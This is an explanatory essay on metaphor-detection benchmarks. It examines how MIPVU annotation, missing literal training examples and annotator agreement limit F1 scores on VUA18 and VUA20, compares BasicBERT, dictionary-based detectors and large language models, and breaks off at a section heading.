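# Missing literal examples and annotator agreement as limits on benchmark scores

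## Metaphor labels, test scores and the claim of an upper bound

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with an attached answer called the gold label. A program scores a system by comparing its answers with the gold labels. In language benchmarks, these labels usually come from annotators, people who label the items independently. When annotators disagree, a discussion, a vote or a senior judge's ruling decides the gold label, a process called adjudication.

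A score depends on the labels as well as on the system. If annotators often disagree, there may be an upper bound on the score that any system can get against their labels. Metaphor detection, the task of finding the words in a text that carry a metaphorical meaning, offers an unusually explicit example. *Metaphor Detection via Explicit Basic Meanings Modelling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) claims that its detector reached this upper bound on part of a standard test. Understanding the claim requires knowing how annotators decide that a word is a metaphor.

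### How annotators decide that a word is a metaphor

Most of the labels go back to the Metaphor Identification Procedure, which the Pragglejaz Group, a team of metaphor scholars, published in *MIP* (2007). The annotator reads the whole text and divides it into lexical units, mostly single words, though a fixed expression like "let alone" counts as one unit. For each unit, the annotator establishes its meaning in context, then looks for a more basic meaning, which is a present-day meaning in other contexts that is more concrete, closer to bodily action, more precise or historically older. The annotator labels the unit a metaphor if it has such a basic meaning and the contextual meaning contrasts with it but can be understood by comparison with it.

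In "This project is such a headache!", an example from Li and colleagues, "headache" means a problem that causes worry. Its basic meaning is a continuous pain in the head. The annotator marks the word as metaphorical because the two meanings differ and the pain helps us understand the worry.

The "in" of "in love" passes every step that "headache" passed. Its basic meaning is spatial and involves a container or a bounded area. Love is neither, but we can understand being in an emotional state by comparison with being inside a place. Few people would call this "in" a metaphor, and Li, Guerin and Lin (2024), in *Finding Challenging Metaphors that Confuse Pretrained Language Models*, give the label as one that may surprise outsiders.

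The comparison step does exclude some words. The Pragglejaz Group analysed a newspaper sentence saying that the Indian politician Sonia Gandhi had "struggled" "for years" to persuade the country that she was "fit to wear the mantle" of the dynasty "into which she married". They marked six of its 27 units as metaphorical: "struggled", "fit", "wear", "mantle", "dynasty" and "into". They did not mark the "for" in "for years". They decided that its basic meaning is the one in "a cup of tea for you", which contrasts with duration, but they found no way to understand duration by comparison with giving someone tea. "Fit" was awkward because two of the criteria for a basic meaning conflicted. The sense of being suitable is older, but the group chose the sense of being healthy because people experience health physically.

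A word's basic meaning is not always its most frequent one. Li and colleagues give the example of "back", whose basic meaning is the rear of the human body, although uses such as "going back" and "back in 1960" are far more common. A collection of texts can therefore contain many uses of such a word but almost none with its basic meaning.

*A Method for Linguistic Metaphor Identification* (Steen, Dorst and colleagues, 2010) describes MIPVU, an extension of MIP by a team at VU University Amsterdam. The team's manual, reprinted in *MIPVU* (Steen, Dorst and colleagues, 2019), keeps the core of MIP and ties it more closely to dictionaries. A basic meaning has to appear in a contemporary dictionary under the same part of speech, so the noun "shift" cannot take its basic meaning from the verb. Two meanings count as distinct if the dictionary numbers them separately, so the choice of dictionary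 can decide a label. For the verb "groom", the team followed the Longman dictionary, which has separate senses for people and animals, rather than Macmillan, which does not.

MIPVU also covers cases that MIP left out. Direct metaphors are words that keep their ordinary meaning inside a comparison, as in "the campsite was like a holiday village". Implicit metaphors are words such as "it" when they refer back to a metaphorical word. When the context doesn't settle whether a use is metaphorical, annotators follow the rule "When In Doubt, Leave It In" and mark the word as metaphor-related, with a code for the doubt. The resulting label is broad. When Uduehi and Bunescu (2023) examined their system's errors in *An Expectation-Realization Model for Metaphor Detection*, they found that the annotators had marked almost any non-literal use as metaphor, including idioms.

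The Amsterdam team applied its procedure to excerpts from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, to create the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus. It contains 117 text fragments in four genres (academic writing, news, fiction and conversation), with a label on every word. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports that the corpus has 186,673 words, of which 24,762, or about 13 percent, are labelled as metaphor. Of those, 15,155 are content words and 9,607, nearly two in five, are function words like the "in" of "in love". A survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), still calls the corpus the primary benchmark for recognising metaphor.

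### Precision, recall and F1

To turn such a corpus into a benchmark, researchers divide it into a training set and a test set. The system learns from the labelled sentences in the training set, then predicts labels for the test set without access to its gold labels.

Simple accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure here because metaphors are the minority. Suppose a test set has 1,000 words and the gold labels make 120 of them metaphors. A program that never predicts a metaphor is right 88 percent of the time and useless. So researchers look at the metaphor class alone. Say a detector marks 110 words as metaphors and 90 of these are metaphors according to the gold labels. Then:

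- Precision, the share of its marks that are correct, is 90/110, or 81.8 percent.
- Recall, the share of the gold metaphors that it found, is 90/120, or 75 percent.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 90 / (110 + 120), or 78.3 percent.

But the detector's accuracy is 95 percent. Real results show the same gap. In *Neural Metaphor Detection in Context*, Gao, Choi and colleagues (2018) tested a baseline that ignores the sentence and labels a word a metaphor if annotators marked it as one more than half the time in the training set. Its accuracy was 90.6 percent, but its F1 was only 54.5.

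F1 measures agreement with the gold labels, even when the labels are wrong. In the example above, the detector raised 20 false alarms. If experts rechecked those words and decided that ten were metaphors after all, the same predictions would score 2 × 100 / (110 + 130), or 83.3 percent, which is five points higher.

### What VUA18 and VUA20 score

Papers on metaphor detection report results on "VUA18" and "VUA20". The two differ mainly in which words count, although they sound like older and newer editions of one test.

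*A Report on the 2018 VUA Metaphor Detection Shared Task* (Leong, Beigman Klebanov and Shutova, 2018) introduced the first widely shared division of the corpus into training and test sets. A shared task is a competition in which teams run their systems on the same data. The organisers randomly chose 27 of the 117 fragments for testing and left 90 for training. Because they divided the corpus by whole texts, a word that occurs only in a test fragment has no training examples, literal or metaphorical. The main track scored nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, except forms of "be", "do" and "have", for a total of 22,196 test items.

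Gao and colleagues kept every token in their 2,694 test sentences, for a total of 50,175. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) then introduced the labels VUA-18 and VUA-20 in their paper on the detector MelBERT, and gave the same total for VUA-18. But the items in Li and colleagues' breakdown of their VUA18 results add up to 43,947. The likely reason, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) mention in their review *Deep Learning-Based Knowledge Injection for Metaphor Detection*, is that the version with more tokens counts punctuation marks and abbreviations as separate tokens, while VUA18 does not.

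| Test set | What it scores | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 shared task, main track | Content words without "be", "do", "have" | 22,196 |
| All-words version of Gao and colleagues | Every token, punctuation included | 50,175 |
| VUA18 in Li and colleagues | Content and function words | 43,947 |
| VUA20 | Content words, to judge by the matching total | 22,196 |

Li and colleagues describe VUA20 as an extended version of VUA18 with more annotations, but only the training set is larger, with 160,154 items against 116,622. The test set is about half the size of VUA18's, and its total is exactly that of the 2018 shared task. The prevalence of metaphor also matches. Choi and colleagues give 17.9 percent for VUA20, and the genre figures in the 2018 report work out to the same number. Yang and colleagues noticed the mismatch too, pointing out that, according to the report on the 2020 shared task,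 it used the same data as in 2018. A system on VUA20 therefore trains on function words as well as content words, but is almost certainly scored on content words alone.

MelBERT gets an F1 of 78.5 on VUA18 and 72.3 on VUA20, but the newer test being harder may not be the only reason for the gap. Choi and colleagues also split the VUA18 result by part of speech and report 75.1 on verbs, 74.6 on adverbs, 70.7 on nouns and 64.4 on adjectives. All four are below the overall figure, so the function words must be raising it. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with an earlier detector, which scored 87.9 on prepositions and 60.4 on nouns. A score near 80 on VUA18 therefore depends a good deal on words like "in". Researchers still report scores on this version. *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (2026), for example, uses the same division into 6,323 training, 1,550 development and 2,694 test sentences.

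### The claim

BasicBERT, the detector of Li and colleagues, compares a word's meaning in the test sentence with its basic meaning. It estimates the basic meaning from literal examples, which are training sentences where the word is labelled "not metaphorical". (The Pragglejaz Group warned that a word they don't mark as metaphorical may still be figurative in another way, such as hyperbole, so these examples may not all be literal.) Some test words have no literal examples because they never occur in the training set or occur there only as metaphors.

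Li and colleagues therefore divided the VUA18 test items into two groups. In 38,825 items the word is covered, meaning that the training set has at least one literal example of it, and in the other 5,122 it is uncovered. BasicBERT scored an F1 of 79.0 on the full test set and 81.1 on the covered words. They write that the second score "reaches the theoretical upper bound" because inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which annotators give the same item the same label, is "around 0.8" for VUA18. They add that "further improvement might lead to overfitting", meaning that a system with a higher score might have learned only the quirks of these labels and nothing more about metaphor. They make the claim only for VUA18. On the covered words of VUA20, BasicBERT scored 74.7.

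One of the two limits in this passage, missing examples, comes from the training set. It affects the 5,122 uncovered items because this kind of detector needs literal sentences to learn from. Adding one labelled literal sentence containing "headache" to the training set would cover that word. Li and colleagues list the gap among their paper's limitations and suggest using dictionaries to fill it.

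Limited agreement affects the gold labels in the test set, which extra training data would not change. It would limit scores on covered words as much as on uncovered ones, and for every system. When six members of the Pragglejaz Group independently labelled a news article, three marked "between" in "diplomatic relations between Jordan and Israel" as a metaphor and three did not. A benchmark has to give such a word one label. Detectors also make mistakes on borderline cases, which made up about half of the missed metaphors and a fifth of the false alarms in a sample of 100 errors on verbs that Gao and colleagues checked by hand.

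An upper bound follows from such disagreements only if three assumptions hold. First, the figure of 0.8 must describe the labels that VUA18 uses. Li and colleagues take the figure from Leong and colleagues, who report a reliability above 0.8 for the corpus, measured as kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance. Second, that kappa must translate into a limit on F1 of about the same size. Third, fitting accidental features of the labels must be the only way a system could score above that limit.

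## How a detector uses literal examples and what can replace them

Missing literal examples can limit only detectors that need them, such as BasicBERT. Other detectors take the basic meaning from a dictionary. Large language models, which power chatbots, have processed almost every common English word in ordinary text before anyone gives them a labelled metaphor.

### From a sentence to a prediction

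Li and colleagues built BasicBERT on RoBERTa, a language model that learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text. RoBERTa turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. "Back" therefore gets one vector in "my back hurts" and a different one in "going back".

Take "headache" in "This project is such a headache!" The detector works in five steps:

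1. RoBERTa reads the sentence and produces a vector *c* for "headache" in this context.
2. The detector samples literal examples of "headache" from the training set, perhaps "she went to bed with a headache". RoBERTa produces a vector for "headache" in each one, and the average of these vectors, *b*, represents the basic meaning.
3. A layer of trained weights takes *c* and *b* together and computes features of the difference between them.
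4. Two more layers make older comparisons, which BasicBERT takes over from MelBERT. One compares *c* with *a*, the vector that RoBERTa produces for the word alone, with no sentence around it. The other compares *c* with *s*, a vector for the whole sentence, to catch words that clash with their surroundings.
5. A final layer combines the three sets of features into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the word is a metaphor.

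Write f₀, f₁ and f₂ for the three comparison layers, and σ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The prediction is then

p = σ(w · [f₀(c, b), f₁(s, c), f₂(c, a)] + k)

where w and k are further trained weights. Training adjusts all the weights to bring p closer to 1 for words with a metaphor label and closer to 0 for the rest. The training labels do two jobs here. They are the answers that the detector learns to give, and they also decide which sentences count as literal examples.

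For an uncovered word, step 2 has nothing to average, so BasicBERT uses *a* in place of *b*. Step 3 then makes the same comparison as step 4, so the new component adds no information about the word.

### Why the word alone is a poor guide

MelBERT and similar detectors treat *a*, the vector of the word alone, as the basic meaning. Li and colleagues object that this vector behaves like an average of all the word's meanings, weighted by how often each occurs. This does little harm if the basic meaning is the most common one. But in a set of texts labelled with word senses, the most common senses of "back" were a former location and travelling backward, rather than its basic meaning, the part of the body.

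An average over all uses of a word can mislead a detector when few of those uses are literal. Suppose that each use of "back" is represented by a vector of two numbers, (1, 0) for bodily uses and (0, 1) for "going back" uses, and that one use in ten is bodily. The average over all uses is then (0.1, 0.9). Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. This average has a similarity of 0.99 with a metaphorical use and 0.11 with a bodily one, so a detector that takes low similarity as a sign of metaphor would label both incorrectly. The average over literal examples alone is (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0 with a metaphorical use and 1 with a bodily one, so the detector would label both correctly.

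Li and colleagues report that BasicBERT recognised "back" as a metaphor in "through the back door" and "somebody's back yard", but the same detector without step 3 did not. One of BasicBERT's literal examples of "back" was a man standing "with his back to the cedar tree".

They also measured the contrast directly on VUA20. The average similarity between a word in context and the same word alone was 0.516 for metaphors and 0.642 for literal uses, a gap of 0.13. The average similarity between the word in context and its basic-meaning vector was −0.082 for metaphors and 0.809 for literal uses, a gap of 0.89.

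The second gap is impressive, but it probably overstates what the basic meaning contributes. Some of the rise for literal uses may come from taking both vectors from inside sentences. Li and colleagues also probably took the measurements after training. If so, RoBERTa had already learned to separate metaphorical and literal uses, which would widen the gap regardless of what the vectors captured about basic meanings. The effect on the score is much smaller.

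### What the literal examples add to the score

Li and colleagues report these scores for BasicBERT and its closest rivals:

| Detector | VUA18 F1 | VUA20 F1 | VUA18 precision | VUA20 precision | VUA18 recall | VUA20 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MelBERT | 78.5 | 72.3 | 80.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| FrameBERT | 78.8 | 73.0 | 82.7 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 67.7 |
| BasicBERT | 79.0 | 73.3 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 78.5 | 73.2 |
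| BasicBERT without step 3 | 78.3 | 72.2 | 81.7 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 69.8 |

The last row shows an ablation, a test in which researchers remove one part of a system to see how much the score falls. Removing the comparison with literal examples lowers the score by 0.7 points on VUA18 and 1.1 on VUA20. The remaining system is close to MelBERT in design and scores within 0.2 points of it on both tests.

The whole gain comes from recall, which rises by 3.4 points on each test, while precision falls by 2.2 and 1.5 points. With literal examples, the detector finds more metaphors but also produces more false positives.

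Li and colleagues trained BasicBERT and MelBERT ten times each from different random starting points and found a statistically significant difference on both tests. FrameBERT, which adds information about the type of situation a word evokes, is a stronger competitor than MelBERT. It trails BasicBERT by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, and Li and colleagues report no significance test for that difference.

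### Whether a literal label marks the basic meaning

Step 2 assumes that a word labeled "not metaphorical" has its basic meaning. The annotation procedure doesn't guarantee this, because annotators also give that label to a word whose meaning contrasts with its basic one if they see no comparison between the two.

The Pragglejaz Group left "for" in "for years" unmarked for this reason. If the Amsterdam annotators did the same, BasicBERT could sample "for years" as an example of the basic meaning of "for". Metonymy, in which a word stands for something connected with it, causes the same problem. Reimann and Scheffler (2025) point out in *Using Large Language Models to Perform MIPVU-Inspired Automatic Metaphor Detection* that MIPVU excludes "The White House" when it means the US government, because the link between the building and the government is not similarity.

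Direct metaphors, such as "holiday village" in a sentence that says a campsite is like one, cause the opposite problem. They are labeled as metaphors, but a detector that looks for a contrast with the basic meaning will find none.

MIPVU helps by having annotators mark doubtful words as metaphors, which should keep most borderline uses out of the pool of literal examples. Li and colleagues don't measure how often a sampled example has the basic meaning. The ablation suggests that this happens often enough to be useful on average, but the examples for many individual words could still lack the basic meaning.

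### Dictionaries in place of literal examples

Annotators look up basic meanings, and a detector can too. *ContrastWSD* (Elzohbi and Zhao, 2023) describes a detector that compares two definitions of a word. One is the definition that fits the sentence, which a separate program chooses from WordNet, a database of English word senses. The other is the word's first definition in Wiktionary, which serves as its basic meaning. RoBERTa turns both definitions into vectors. The detector learns from the difference between them and has extra layers that relate each definition to the word in its sentence.

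ContrastWSD scored 79.5 on VUA18 and 73.1 on VUA20, averaged over five training runs. When Elzohbi and Zhao ran MelBERT themselves, it scored 78.7 and 72.4, so the definitions added 0.8 and 0.7 points, about what literal examples add to BasicBERT. We can't tell from these figures which of the two methods is better, because BasicBERT and ContrastWSD are only half a point apart, while FrameBERT's score on VUA18 differs by 0.8 points between Li and colleagues' table (78.8) and Elzohbi and Zhao's (78.0).

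Dictionaries also have gaps. Where the program found no WordNet sense, ContrastWSD used the word itself in place of the definition, much as BasicBERT does for an uncovered word. Elzohbi and Zhao also removed all such items from the training and test data and retrained every detector. ContrastWSD's advantage over MelBERT then grew to 1.4 points on VUA18 and 1.3 on VUA20. This would be expected if definitions help only where they exist, though the smaller training sets may have contributed. The pruned VUA18 was a harder test, and ContrastWSD's score fell from 79.5 to 73.8. WordNet has no entries for prepositions, so the pruning probably removed many of the function words that raise VUA18 scores.

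Choosing the right sense is also difficult. Maudslay and Teufel (2022), in *Metaphorical Polysemy Detection*, warned their annotators that a word's basic meaning need not be the first definition listed or the most frequent one. Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Adversarial Multi-task Learning for End-to-end Metaphor Detection*, assumed that the most common sense was the basic one, but they give "dream" as a case where this fails. The verb's most common sense in WordNet is to indulge in a fantasy, not the literal sense of having experiences while asleep.

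In *A Reproducible Multi-Architecture Baseline for Token-Level Chinese Metaphor Identification*, Wu (2026) used a corpus of 35,746 tokens labelled under MIPVU and took basic meanings from the *Modern Chinese Dictionary*, usually the first sense. The dictionary had entries for 5,094 of the corpus's 7,123 distinct words, or 71.5 percent. The rest were mainly proper nouns, specialised compounds and rare expressions, and the detector received a vector of zeros for them.

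Wu adapted MelBERT to use these definitions. Wu describes the English MelBERT as using WordNet definitions too, but Li and colleagues, Elzohbi and Zhao, and Reimann and Scheffler describe it as using the word alone. With only the dictionary comparison, the detector scored 72.8, compared with 71.4 for a Chinese RoBERTa with no such component and 72.1 for a version that compared the word only with its sentence. So the dictionary adds about a point in Chinese as well.

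None of these studies reports a separate score for words without literal examples. They show that a dictionary can replace literal examples with about the same results across a whole test set, but not that it makes detection as accurate for words without literal examples as for words with them.

### Verbs that RoBERTa has seen only in ordinary text

RoBERTa's original training text contains common verbs many times, so a detector built on it might not need labelled sentences for each verb. Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026), in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, tested this by removing every labelled use of 30 verbs, including "make", "go" and "regard", from the training data, a total of 2,358 out of 17,240 items. They then trained a plain RoBERTa classifier and tested it on 600 of the removed items and on 300 uses of 30 other verbs that had stayed in the training data.

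The classifier's F1 was 81.7 for verbs with training examples and 67.2 for verbs without. Precision fell from 86.4 to 81.1, and recall fell further, from 77.6 to 57.3. Without labelled examples of a verb, most of the classifier's errors were missed metaphors, which is consistent with the finding that BasicBERT's literal examples raise recall.

Kurtyigit and colleagues also replaced each verb with a blank. On the verbs without training examples, the classifier then scored 68.1, slightly better than with the verb visible. It had only the surrounding words to use, so whatever RoBERTa had learned about the verb itself had not been helping. The classifier also did no better on verbs that are more frequent in general English.

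The paper presents the result as encouraging because context alone gives scores well above the 50 expected from random guessing. The result is less encouraging on the question of missing examples, because these verbs are some of the most common in English, and exposure to them in ordinary text did not make up for the missing labels.

The missing examples may account for less than the full 14.5-point difference, however. With the verb blanked out, the classifier still scored 74.6 on the verbs with training examples, 6.5 points higher than on the others, so some of the difference may come from easier sentences. The test was also stricter than BasicBERT's coverage gap in one respect, because it removed metaphorical examples as well as literal ones.

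### Large language models as metaphor annotators

A much larger model might use its knowledge of words better. Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan (2024), in *Science is Exploration*, note that a transformer, the type of neural network behind both RoBERTa and large language models, does not obviously store a word's basic meaning. But one can ask a large language model for it. They turned MIP into a prompt (written instructions) with two worked examples. According to the summary by Fuoli, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphor Identification Using Large Language Models*, the best model, GPT-4o, found every metaphor in 74 percent of the sentences, which came from a well-known book on metaphor, and gave 65 percent of the basic meanings correctly. All the models marked too many words as metaphors.

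Reimann and Scheffler had a model apply MIPVU to the VUA20 test set one step at a time, using a procedure that requires no literal examples. The model first explained what the word meant in the sentence. It then wrote a dictionary entry for the word and picked the most concrete sense. Next it judged whether the two meanings referred to the same concept and, if not, whether they were similar. A word counted as a metaphor if its two meanings were distinct but similar.

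The results were poor. Working from their own dictionary entries, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and a model from Mistral got F1 scores between 29 and 33. With 3,982 metaphors among 22,196 words, a program that marked every word as a metaphor would score 30.4. The best result, 43, came from the smaller Llama with senses from WordNet and a separate program to choose between them. MelBERT scores 72.3 on the same test. (Reimann and Scheffler's results table prints MelBERT's figures under their other corpus, a set of Reddit posts, apparently by mistake.)

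Their error counts show where the procedure failed. With no example in the prompt, the smaller Llama missed 1,649 metaphors. It failed to find a more basic meaning in only 170 of these cases, but in 1,202 it wrongly decided that the two meanings referred to the same concept. This often happened with words such as "make". The false alarms had a similar cause. For "conversation", the model produced two descriptions of people talking to each other, did not recognise them as the same concept, and then found them similar, so it labelled the word a metaphor. The models could usually supply a basic meaning but could not tell when two meanings were different enough to count. By convention, MIPVU's annotators can decide this by checking whether the dictionary numbers the senses separately.

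Other prompts have done no better on these labels. In *The Struggles of Large Language Models* (2025), Reimann and Scheffler again got unsatisfactory results from Llama and GPT models, with or without examples in the prompt. According to Fuoli and colleagues' summary, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 sentences from the Amsterdam corpus and reached an F1 of 30.4 at best.

In April 2026, *Not all ANIMALs are equal* reported VUA18 scores of 34.1 for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 33.0 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, compared with 78.2 for MelBERT. On MOH-X, a set of 647 short sentences with one target verb each, Gemini scored 84.9 and Claude 82.2, both above MelBERT's 80.6. MelBERT had been trained on VUA18, so MOH-X was new material for all three.

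The models can recognise a metaphor when the contrast is obvious. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) gave open models four examples and then sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". The larger Llama 3.1 labelled 91.5 percent of the adjectives correctly, and a large Qwen model from Alibaba labelled 93 percent correctly. Li and colleagues dropped a set of verbs because the models did not do well enough on it. The adjective results suggest that the conventions of the Amsterdam labels are the main obstacle, more than ignorance of the words.

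### Guidelines, fine-tuning and invented examples

If conventions are the obstacle, supplying them to the model should help. Fuoli and colleagues compared three ways of doing so on 94 film reviews, in which they had marked 2,599 metaphorical expressions by hand. They described the task in a prompt, let the model retrieve rules from their annotators' codebook, or fine-tuned it, which means training it further on labelled reviews. They used 80 percent of the reviews for fine-tuning and tested the fine-tuned model on the rest.

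OpenAI's o3 had a median F1 of 73 with a bare description of the task and 74 with the codebook. Worked examples with explanations raised it to 76. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, had the best result, 79, after fine-tuning. So the codebook's written rules added little compared with labelled examples. Even after fine-tuning, many of the metaphors the model missed were highly conventional, such as the "near" in "the very near future".

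In Wu's Chinese study, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters (trained weights) scored 61.6 even after fine-tuning, 11 points below the adapted MelBERT, mostly because its recall was lower. The score depended heavily on the answer format, ranging from 0.9 to 62.8 in single runs with different formats. The lowest score was due to a length limit that cut off the answers during training. Wu also trained only a small set of added weights, so more thorough fine-tuning might do better.

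Language models can also write the missing examples. In *Curriculum-style Data Augmentation for LLM-based Metaphor Detection*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write new literal and metaphorical sentences for training items that a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, got wrong, then fine-tuned the smaller model in several rounds. Its F1 on 300 sentences from MOH-X rose from 67.1 to 86.6. In their ablation, ordinary fine-tuning without the new sentences already reached 86.0, which contradicts their claim that the gain came mainly from those sentences. The new sentences helped more on TroFi, a harder set of newspaper sentences, where F1 was 73.6 with them and 71.0 without.

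This is close to the obvious remedy for BasicBERT, which would be to have a language model write a few literal sentences for each uncovered word. But Jia and colleagues chose words based on the model's mistakes rather than on missing literal examples, and they did not test on the Amsterdam labels for which BasicBERT has its gap.

### Which of these scores can be compared

| Study | Test material | Best large language model | Smaller trained detector |
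|---|---|---|---|
| Reimann and Scheffler | VUA20 | 43 (Llama 3.1 8B, prompted) | 72.3 (MelBERT) |
| *Not all ANIMALs are equal* | VUA18 | 34.1 (Gemini 2.5, prompted) | 78.2 (MelBERT) |
| *Not all ANIMALs are equal* | MOH-X | 84.9 (Gemini 2.5, prompted) | 80.6 (MelBERT) |
| Jia and colleagues | 300 sentences from MOH-X | 86.6 (Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned) | 79.9 (AdMul, from Zhang and Liu) |
| Wu | Chinese corpus | 61.6 (Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned) | 72.8 (adapted MelBERT) |
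| Fuoli and colleagues | Film reviews | 79 (GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned) | none tested |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The 79 on film reviews is not comparable to BasicBERT's 79.0 on VUA18, because Fuoli and colleagues marked whole phrases, while MIPVU marks single words. They also report the median of scores for individual reviews, while the VUA18 figure pools all the test words.

The rows also differ in their share of metaphors, which affects the scores. Half of Jia and colleagues' sample is metaphors, so marking everything as a metaphor would score 66.7 there, against 30.4 on VUA20. Their Llama model's 67.1 before fine-tuning was hardly better than that, although it would look respectable beside the VUA20 scores. Kurtyigit and colleagues' test sets are also half metaphors. On the ordinary VUA verb test, where metaphors make up 30 percent, their classifier scored 71.6 with all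 the training data and 70.6 without the 30 verbs.

The language models Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 both date from 2025, so their low scores on VUA18 are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

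## Counting the words without literal examples and what they cost

BasicBERT's F1 on VUA18 is 81.1 for words with a literal example in the training set and 67.3 for words without one. The missing examples may account for only part of this 13.8-point gap, because the words without one are also rare, and detectors that make no special use of literal examples do worse on these words too.

### How to audit a test set

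A coverage audit needs the labelled training set, the test set and a detector's predictions. It has five steps:

1. Normalise the words. Decide whether "Headache", "headache" and "headaches" are one word or three. Keep parts of speech apart, as MIPVU does.
2. For each word, count the literal and the metaphorical examples in the training set.
3. Split the test items into three groups: covered words (at least one literal example), metaphor-only words (metaphorical examples but no literal ones) and unseen words (no examples at all).
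4. Score each group separately, and report its size and its prevalence of metaphor next to its F1.
5. Put a confidence interval around each score and around the gaps between them.

The choice in step 1 can reclassify many items. In *An analysis of language models for metaphor recognition* (2020), Neidlein, Wiesenbach and Markert counted each inflected form as a separate word. In the all-words version of the test, 4,847 items were unseen, but for 879 of them the training set had another inflected form of the same word. For the content words of the shared task, 4,050 items were unseen, and 918 of them had another form in the training set. Merging inflected forms would therefore shrink the unseen group by about a fifth.

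Step 4 requires prevalence because F1 tends to rise with it. Neidlein and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, and tested it on unseen words in the all-words version. Its F1 was 63.8 on words with another inflected form in the training set and 47.4 on words with no related form there. They take this as a sign that the detector generalises from related forms.

But 24.0 percent of the items with an inflected relative were metaphors, compared with 10.7 percent of the items without one. The reported figures imply that, among words with an inflected relative, BERT found about two thirds of the metaphors and wrongly marked 13 percent of the literal uses. If only 10.7 percent of those items had been metaphors, the same two rates would have given an F1 of about 48. So the difference in the share of metaphors could account for nearly all of the advantage in F1.

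Step 5 is harder than it looks because test items come in groups. Ten uses of "back", or a hundred words from one newspaper article, are not independent pieces of evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for such groups made the standard errors on three language model tests 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large.

A score like F1 is not a simple average over items, so the practical way to get a confidence interval is to draw whole groups at random with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the interval. The software library in *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups this way. But the VUA test set has only 27 text fragments, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual intervals fail on small samples, including grouped ones. It would be sensible to resample by word as well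 as by fragment and report the wider interval.

### The counts for VUA18 and VUA20

Li and colleagues carried out most of steps 2 to 4 for BasicBERT, but without separating unseen words from metaphor-only ones:

| Group | Items | Distinct words | Items per word | F1 | F1 without step 3 of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUA18, covered | 38,825 | 3,874 | 10.0 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| VUA18, uncovered | 5,122 | 2,915 | 1.8 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
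| VUA20, covered | 18,060 | 4,076 | 4.4 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| VUA20, uncovered | 4,136 | 2,539 | 1.6 | 68.2 | 68.2 |

Uncovered items make up 11.7 percent of the VUA18 test set (5,122 of 43,947) and 18.6 percent of VUA20 (4,136 of 22,196). The paper gives 13 and 22 percent. Those figures appear to come from dividing by the covered items instead of all items, which gives 13.2 and 22.9 percent.

The gap looks much bigger when counted in distinct words. Literal examples are missing for 43 percent of the words in VUA18 and 38 percent in VUA20. Most of these words are rare, averaging fewer than two test items each.

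Uncovered words are either unseen in training or occur there only as metaphors. Subtracting Neidlein and colleagues' counts of unseen items from Li and colleagues' counts of uncovered items leaves 275 metaphor-only items in VUA18 and 86 in VUA20. These numbers are uncertain because Neidlein and colleagues found about 400 more distinct words in each test set than Li and colleagues did. The two teams probably normalised words differently, perhaps in how they treated capital letters. Still, the subtraction suggests that most uncovered words are unseen.

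The distinction affects how a detector fails. For an unseen word, the detector can use only the sentence and what its language model learned from ordinary text. For a metaphor-only word, all its labelled examples are metaphorical, so it may learn to mark the word as a metaphor wherever it appears. It would then find most of the word's metaphorical uses but get the literal ones wrong.

Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but rough ones can be calculated from their F1 and accuracy figures. If every item were independent, the gap between covered and uncovered words would be 13.8 ± 2.5 points on VUA18 and 6.5 ± 2.8 points on VUA20. If grouping tripled these margins, as in the worst of Miller's three cases, the VUA18 gap would still be clearly above zero but the VUA20 gap would not.

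### The cost in F1

To see what the uncovered words cost the overall score, take one group of test items. Let G be the number of gold metaphors in it, D the number of items that the detector marks as metaphors, and T the number that are both. Then

F1 = 2T / (G + D).

The F1 for the whole test set is the sum of the two groups' numerators divided by the sum of their denominators. This makes it an average of their F1 scores, weighted by each group's share of the total G + D. A group with few metaphors and few words marked as metaphors therefore has little weight, however many items it contains.

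Li and colleagues don't report G + D for each group, but we can recover it. Let E be the number of errors, meaning missed metaphors plus false alarms. Then E = G + D − 2T, so 1 − F1 = E / (G + D), and

G + D = E / (1 − F1).

The accuracy figures give E, the number of errors. BasicBERT was 87.4 percent accurate on the uncovered words of VUA18, so it made about 645 errors in 5,122 items. Dividing by 1 − 0.673 gives 1,974. It was 94.7 percent accurate on the covered words, so it made about 2,058 errors there, and dividing by 1 − 0.811 gives 10,888. The weight of the uncovered words is then 1,974 / (1,974 + 10,888), or about 15 percent. The same calculation for VUA20 gives 21 percent. These weights can be checked against the scores that Li and colleagues report for the full test sets, and the weighted averages match them at 79.0 and 73.3.

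If BasicBERT did as well on uncovered words as on covered ones, its overall F1 would rise to its score on covered words, a gain of 2.1 points on VUA18 (81.1 − 79.0) and 1.4 points on VUA20 (74.7 − 73.3). These gains are large for this field, where FrameBERT and BasicBERT are 0.2 or 0.3 points apart. They are also the most that closing the gap could add, and literal examples might not close it.

### Whether missing examples cause the gap

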